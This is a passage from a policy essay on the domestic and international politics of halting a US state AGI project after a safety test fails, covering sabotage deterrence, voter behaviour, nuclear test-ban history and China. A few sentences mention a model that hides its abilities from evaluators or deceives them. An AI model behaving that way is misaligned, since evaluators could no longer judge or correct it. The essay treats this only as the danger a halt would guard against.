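The political scientist James Fearon doubts that Y would ever be as large as MAIM assumes. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with AGI could not be confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike. It could not test such a complex operation in advance, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways to deliver its weapons. If governments accepted this, the rival would gain less by racing, which would make it easier to deter. The halted state's threat would be less believable because it would have less reason to attack, but it would also need the threat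 less.

Mueller, writing in the same collection, cautions that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. He also warns that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice a valuable asset to destroy one of its opponent's that is worth more. The United States would have more to lose in such an exchange if it had paused while ahead. If it damaged part of a smaller Chinese program and China responded in kind, it could lose the larger stock of chips it was counting on to restart.

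Once a government has declared its own model too dangerous, its threat to restart training loses force. The threat of sabotage has an advantage here, because disabling the rival's project would not require the government to train anything. Sabotage is therefore most useful as a threat when the danger from AI is greatest, provided that the government fears the rival's system more than it fears a war.

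### Hiding, hardening and rushing

MAIM requires each state to leave its project open to attack. Barnett and Scher describe a narrow acceptable range for security, which must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to watch the work and disrupt it. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably both high now, because leading systems need many thousands of chips, but that this could change. They rate the risk of war in a world of mutual sabotage as high, as they do for a US national project, but the risk of losing control of AI as only medium.

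A state AGI project that had just halted would find this openness especially hard to accept, because a rival could steal its idle model. It would want the best security it could get, which would also make it harder for China to see that work had stopped. The commenter who defended MAIM counted the theft of a model as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between two states. By that logic, China could respond to an American halt by stealing the idle model and claim to be restoring the balance.

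Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would refuse to accept vulnerability and would instead harden its project, threaten massive retaliation for any attack and make its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. If the project had safety gates, this approach would also make it very hard for rivals to see a halt.

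Hardening projects against sabotage could also leave only the most dangerous threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds some promise in deterrence because it would slow both sides, though it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missiles alone. A government might covertly cause a small disruption during a rival's breakout, but it would be far more reluctant to start a missile war.

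The temptation to rush may be the most serious of these problems. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack, so the threat gives states a reason to finish quickly. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had come, each side would, according to the RAND commentary, watch the other with near paranoia in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A rival that believed an attack was coming would have good reason to speed up while the leader was halted. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed steps of escalation and better information would reduce it. They may be right if the two governments agree on those steps beforehand. A threat improvised after a safety gate had triggered a halt would lack the measures meant to make MAIM stable but still have its disadvantages.

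### Resilience, or threats within an agreement

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would put most of the effort into resilience, such as better cybersecurity, backup systems and protection for critical infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to use resilience to deter conflict, without disrupting American progress.

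Resilience could make a pause easier, although neither proposal is a plan for pausing. It reduces Y, the harm a rival could do by moving ahead, so a government would have less to fear from stopping and less need to threaten anyone. It would also make both countries' AI projects harder to sabotage, so a government could not fully pursue both resilience and MAIM. Resilience takes years to build, but unlike a threat, it does not depend on guessing what the rival believes.

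Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to agreements. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless each could detect violations and stop them. A threat attached to an agreed pause would have a better chance than one made without an agreement. Both governments would have accepted the red line, inspectors would supply evidence, and the rival would lose little by waiting because the leader had stopped too. If the gain from cheating were equal to the loss from sabotage, and the loss from waiting were a tenth as large, q would have to exceed only 55 percent, so the 64 percent that was too low in the first example would be enough.

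The threat of sabotage that backs such an agreement could also undermine it, because a government that expected its rival to attack over a suspected violation might refuse to let inspectors see where it kept its chips.

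## The political price at home of ordering a pause

A president who halted a state AGI project would suffer political damage at once. Critics could count the idle chips, the months lost and the models China had released in the meantime. If the halt prevented a catastrophe, nobody would see the catastrophe, and critics could say the danger had never existed.

### How voters treat prevention

American disaster policy has a similar problem, because voters reward relief more than prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 across 3,141 counties with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood protection. It controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party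 about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county. Preparedness spending brought the party no measurable gain, although each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Voters responded about as much to relief given over three years as to relief given just before an election, so shortsightedness in the usual sense doesn't seem to be the reason. But they rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris, for example, won no votes. A halt at a safety gate wouldn't give individuals any money either.

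The comparison may understate the problem. Voters ignored preparedness spending but did not punish it, and few would have noticed what it cost. If China took the lead during a halt, the loss would be large and obvious.

Voters sometimes support prevention after a disaster frightens them. Healy and Malhotra write that experts warned about California's levees for years, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. A president could therefore defend a halt more easily after a public accident, like the break-in at Hugging Face, than after a failed test inside a classified project.

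Voters may value prevention more than election results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. This could be consistent with the election results, since people can approve of prevention in a survey and still vote on other issues. But a president who underestimates that support, as legislators do, will expect no reward for caution.

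### Promises, threats and backing down

Research on audience costs gives some reason to doubt that voters would heavily punish a president who broke a public promise to halt. The threat of that punishment is supposed to be part of what makes the promise credible.

Most of this research is about military threats. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that people can punish a leader for two reasons after an empty threat. They may dislike the inconsistency, or they may dislike that the leader threatened force at all, which the paper calls a "belligerence cost". A promise to stop training an AI system threatens nobody, so only the first reason would apply, and the penalty for breaking the promise could be smaller than the penalty for an empty threat.

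*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) adds that when people punish a leader for backing down, their main reason may be that the leader seems incompetent, and that earlier experiments did not separate this from concern for the nation's reputation. A president who restarted training early could avoid looking incompetent by citing new intelligence about China.

The same research suggests that a president should publicize the gate early. A president who had promised to win the race and then stopped would look inconsistent and incompetent. If the president had instead announced at the start that the project would stop whenever it failed a test, he or she would be keeping a promise by stopping.

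Voters also care what the other country gets. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) compared backing down with the other ways a crisis could end, and found that approval rose most when the foreign country made a concession. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016), a survey experiment on international disputes, found that in certain conflicts approval depended on how fair the outcome seemed. A president gained the most approval from an even division, and so had reason to take risks to avoid getting less. Aggressive words from the foreign leader made compromise less valuable to the president and war more popular.

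These experiments concern military crises, so their results may not apply to halting a training run. Still, a one-sided halt would look like an uneven bargain, and it could become much harder to defend if a Chinese leader boasted about overtaking the United States.

### Whether a hawk can stop more cheaply

Richard Nixon, a lifelong anticommunist, visited China in 1972, and "only Nixon could go to China" became a saying about which leaders can make peace without political damage at home. Mattes and Weeks tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). Participants judged a hawkish or dovish president who either made a conciliatory gesture to an adversary or kept to the status quo. The gesture raised disapproval of both, by 35 percentage points for the dove and 12 for the hawk, as Mattes and Weeks reported in Good Authority, a political science publication. The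 hawk still had an advantage after participants learned how the adversary had responded.

The usual explanation is that voters know less than the president and have to judge the decision partly by who makes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all failed gates reveal a real danger and the rest are false alarms. A hawkish president would halt for 80 percent of the real dangers and 10 percent of the false alarms. A dovish one would halt for all of the real dangers and 60 percent of the false alarms. Voters could then be 89 percent sure that the danger was real if the hawk halted, but only about 63 percent sure if the dove did. The hawk would persuade more people, but the drawback of relying on a hawk is that training would continue through one real danger in five.

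Two-thirds of Americans in a July 1971 poll thought Nixon's planned trip to China was a good idea, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, so the story that he defied a hostile public is partly a myth. He had just announced the trip, though, so his reputation may have persuaded some of them.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can make such deals too, but must concede more to get them ratified. They rely on a formal model of how the Senate approves arms control treaties and a comparison of two pairs of cases, rather than an experiment. In the model, the president and a few specialists in Congress know whether the adversary will keep its word, while most senators do not. A dovish president might want arms cuts even if the adversary would cheat, so the other senators wait for a hawkish specialist to endorse the treaty. That specialist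 can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

Nixon conceded little at home to secure his 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union. The military got money for a new submarine and a new bomber, but the administration had wanted both anyway. Jimmy Carter, whom many senators considered a dove, offered increases in defense spending to win support for the next treaty. He came close to a deal before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made the necessary concessions too great. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernization of American nuclear weapons.

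| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 in 1963 | 83% | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 in 1972 | 98% | 98% |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 in 1988 | 98% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 in 1999 | 100% | 7% |
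| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 in 2003 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 in 2010 | 90% | 32% |

A president could halt a state project without a treaty, and so wouldn't need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. But Congress would control the project's money, and its hawks would probably want something in return for their support. The obvious request would be more chips, so that the project could restart quickly. Granting it would make the halt easier to order, but would also give China more reason to doubt it.

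Kreps, Saunders and Schultz note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. Beijing might be more likely to object to spending on chips, because they would feed the program that had supposedly stopped. Better cyber defenses would be a safer offer, because they would reduce the harm a Chinese lead could do and would not speed up the restart.

### The pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy

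The fight over nuclear testing shows that officials inside a government can resist a halt even when its leader wants one. In the mid-1950s Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly because it hurt the country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954. But Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, fervently supported testing and played down the danger of fallout. He and senior Pentagon officials believed that tests kept the United States ahead. According to Burr and Montford, Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the commission, and the question stayed deadlocked for years.

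In 1958 the Soviet Union halted its tests, and Eisenhower now had scientists of his own who could answer the commission's experts. His Science Advisory Committee, which had gained influence after Sputnik, made a technical case for limiting tests and for checking that others had stopped.

The Pentagon kept up constant pressure to resume testing during the moratorium. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, would have accepted imperfect inspections as long as they discouraged cheating, but conservative senators from Eisenhower's own party insisted on an ironclad inspection system. Nobody could meet that demand, so it was a respectable way to oppose a ban.

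According to Jacobson and Stein, supporters of new weapons could also argue for almost any weapon by saying that the United States had to stay ahead, so they did not have to defend it on its merits. Officials who wanted to keep training after a model failed a safety gate could make the same argument without discussing the test result.

John F. Kennedy strongly supported a nuclear test ban in his 1960 campaign. By the summer of 1961, his political and military advisers feared that the Soviets were testing secretly and pressed him to resume American testing. A Gallup poll that July found that the public favored testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library. Many American diplomats thought he had just looked weak at his summit with Khrushchev, which made further restraint riskier for him.

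Kennedy resisted both his advisers and the polls and held off nuclear testing until the Soviets announced their own tests, so a president can withstand such pressure for a while. But the Soviets had apparently not tested for more than two years. If they had been testing every few days, he would have found it much harder to wait. A president who halted an AI project while rivals continued would be under that greater pressure.

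The harm from continuing nuclear tests was also visible to the public under Kennedy, while the harm from continuing an AI project might not be. By 1959 fallout had turned up in milk and wheat from northern states, according to the JFK Library, and parents could worry about milk without understanding nuclear physics. A model that hides its abilities from its evaluators gives the public no comparable sign of danger.

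By 1963 Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, to get a test ban treaty through the Senate. Their testimony against it would have doomed it, and that April they had argued that only vigorous testing in every environment could secure American superiority. They supported the treaty after the White House accepted their conditions, which included better monitoring and continued testing underground. Many supporters of a ban had hoped to end underground testing too. Kennedy also lobbied doubtful Republicans, and about three-quarters of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty.

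### Investors, voters and Trump in 2026

Ordering a pause in AI development could crash the stock market, a risk Eisenhower did not face with a nuclear test ban. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40 percent of the market was tied to AI, along with a record one-third of American wealth. If news of a halt cut the value of AI shares by 20 percent, the whole market would fall by about 8 percent even if other shares held steady. People would see the loss in their retirement accounts long before anyone could judge whether the halt had been wise.

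The fall might be smaller if the government explained that only its own project had stopped. OpenAI kept its public services running while it paused training, and a state could let companies do the same. But investors might reasonably wonder whether the companies' next models had the same flaw. If the state project had absorbed the leading companies, a halt would directly delay their future products.

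Some of the people who would normally lead the opposition to a pause have asked for a slower pace. Sam Altman told reporters in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that doing so was "in everyone's interest". Such support would help a president defend a pause. But the companies want an arrangement that also binds their competitors, and they might oppose a halt that left Chinese companies free to take their customers.

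Polls on slowing AI are hard to use as a guide to how the public would react to a pause. A question that leaves out China measures whether people like caution but not whether they would accept second place, and the experiments on fairness suggest that many would not. Support can also be shallow. A December 2010 Pew survey cited by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz found that most Americans supported New START, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Such weak opinions could easily change once opponents started advertising.

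President Trump's position varied with the occasion. On September 14, 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for his meeting with Xi Jinping. Yet that same month Trump was refusing to slow AI down, and the task force he announced days after the White House accord on safety practices made American leadership its first priority.

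The voluntary accord could make a halt easier to explain, though it would not force anyone to halt. A president who had asked companies to follow safety practices could say that the government's own project had to meet at least the same standard. But every promise to stay ahead of China would make stopping look more like a retreat.

Trump may be better placed than most presidents to order a pause. He has a reputation for confronting China, and the Constitution bars him from another term. But voters could still punish his party, and Republicans hoping to succeed him would have strong reason to object.

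### Halting in secret

A classified project could avoid much of this by stopping in secret. Share prices would not fall, and opponents in Congress could not campaign against a halt they did not know about. If the problem took only a few weeks to fix, the president might never have to defend the decision.

If the dispute over a halt were secret, people outside the government and the project who would have supported a halt could not press for one. In the 1950s, public anger about fallout gave Eisenhower a reason to overrule officials who wanted more nuclear tests. In a secret dispute, the president would hear mostly from the military, the intelligence agencies and the project's managers, many of whom would have joined the project to win the race. Scientists outside the project could not say that the failed safety test was alarming.

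A halt that leaks also does a president more damage than one that is announced. Suppose that announcing a halt would lose a president 10 points of approval but gain 4 from people who favor caution, for a net loss of 6. A secret halt would lower approval only if it leaked, but then by 15 points, because the president would also have to explain the secrecy. Secrecy is then the better choice only if the chance of a leak is below 40 percent. If the chance of a leak is 10 percent each month, the total risk is 27 percent over three months and 47 percent over six. On these invented numbers, secrecy is the better choice for a three-month halt but not for a six-month one.

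If voters didn't know about the promise to stop, the president also couldn't count on public opinion to help enforce it. Nobody outside the government would complain if officials restarted early.

### What a Chinese leader has to fear

A Chinese leader who matched an American halt would face no election. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that hawks are better placed to make peace in a democracy because they can persuade voters, but that doves have the advantage in an autocracy. Voters there cannot remove the leader, so persuading them matters less, and doves are free to act on their wish to cooperate. In Goldfien's two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, a hawkish elected leader (Ronald Reagan and Menachem Begin) made peace with a dovish autocrat (Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat).

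Some autocrats do answer to senior officials. Goldfien expects a hawkish reputation to count for little with these officials too, because they tend to be experienced in foreign affairs and often supply the leader's information, so they can judge a deal for themselves. If Goldfien is right, Americans hoping for a Chinese response should pay less attention to whether the leader sounds tough in public and more to what the leader and those officials believe about the danger.

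The Soviet record fits this fairly well. Gorbachev kept extending his unilateral nuclear test moratorium, which an elected leader might not have survived politically, and senior officials proposed ending it. When Andrei Sakharov objected to more tests, Khrushchev could simply silence him.

However, Goldfien chose two cases in which peace succeeded, so we cannot tell from them how often officials stopped a dovish autocrat from seeking peace. An autocrat who loses the support of the army or the security services may also face far worse consequences than a leader who loses an election.

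AI could weaken the argument in another way. Chinese officials who know a great deal about American foreign policy may know as little as American senators about whether a test result proves that a model is deceiving its evaluators. They might then trust a hawkish leader's judgment more than a dovish one's. It would help if Chinese engineers had already run the American test on their own models and could tell those officials what they found.

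A leader with few constraints could match a rival's halt quickly, without having to win over a legislature, but could also end it quickly and would suffer little for breaking a promise to the public. An American president could therefore rely less on an announcement from Beijing than on a change that American satellites could see.

### Ways to lower the price

Support from both parties would be easiest to win before the project begins, when neither knows who will be president when the gate triggers a pause. Each therefore has some reason to want a rule it could defend in office. The most useful supporters would be members of Congress known for their hostility to China, because other members would take their approval as a sign that the rule was safe. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz warn that a supporter can always come back and ask for more, so an early endorsement might not hold. Polarization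 has also made support from the other party harder to win. Democratic presidents won 76 percent of Republican senators' votes for the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, but only 32 percent for New START in 2010.

Outside experts can help a president stand up to the project's own staff, as Eisenhower's science advisers did. Their reputations matter as much as their knowledge. If everyone on the safety board had called for a pause before the project started, the public would learn little from its vote to halt. A board that included weapons scientists and former intelligence officials would take longer to agree on a halt, but its decision would be harder to dismiss. Experts can't always settle the dispute, though. The Panofsky panel's report on Soviet cheating in 1961 was inconclusive, and neither side had to give up its arguments.

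A fixed end date limits how much harm opponents can claim a halt will do. Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear testing for one year, which was easier to accept than a permanent ban, and he then extended the halt despite constant pressure from the Pentagon. A president could similarly announce a three-month halt and ask for more time if the repair needed it. But each extension would reopen the argument, with a smaller lead over rivals each time. If the end date fell just before an election, the president might also restart for reasons unrelated to the model.

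A matching step by China would probably do the most to protect the president from criticism at home. The president could then rebut the complaint that the halt was unfair and present China's step as a concession won from Beijing. But a president who stops first would face criticism until China followed, which it might never do. The president would also need public proof of China's step. If the only proof were a classified report that a Chinese data center was using less power, the president would know that the halt had worked but could not use the report to answer critics. The two governments could agree to announce their steps on the same day, or China could let journalists film an idle site.
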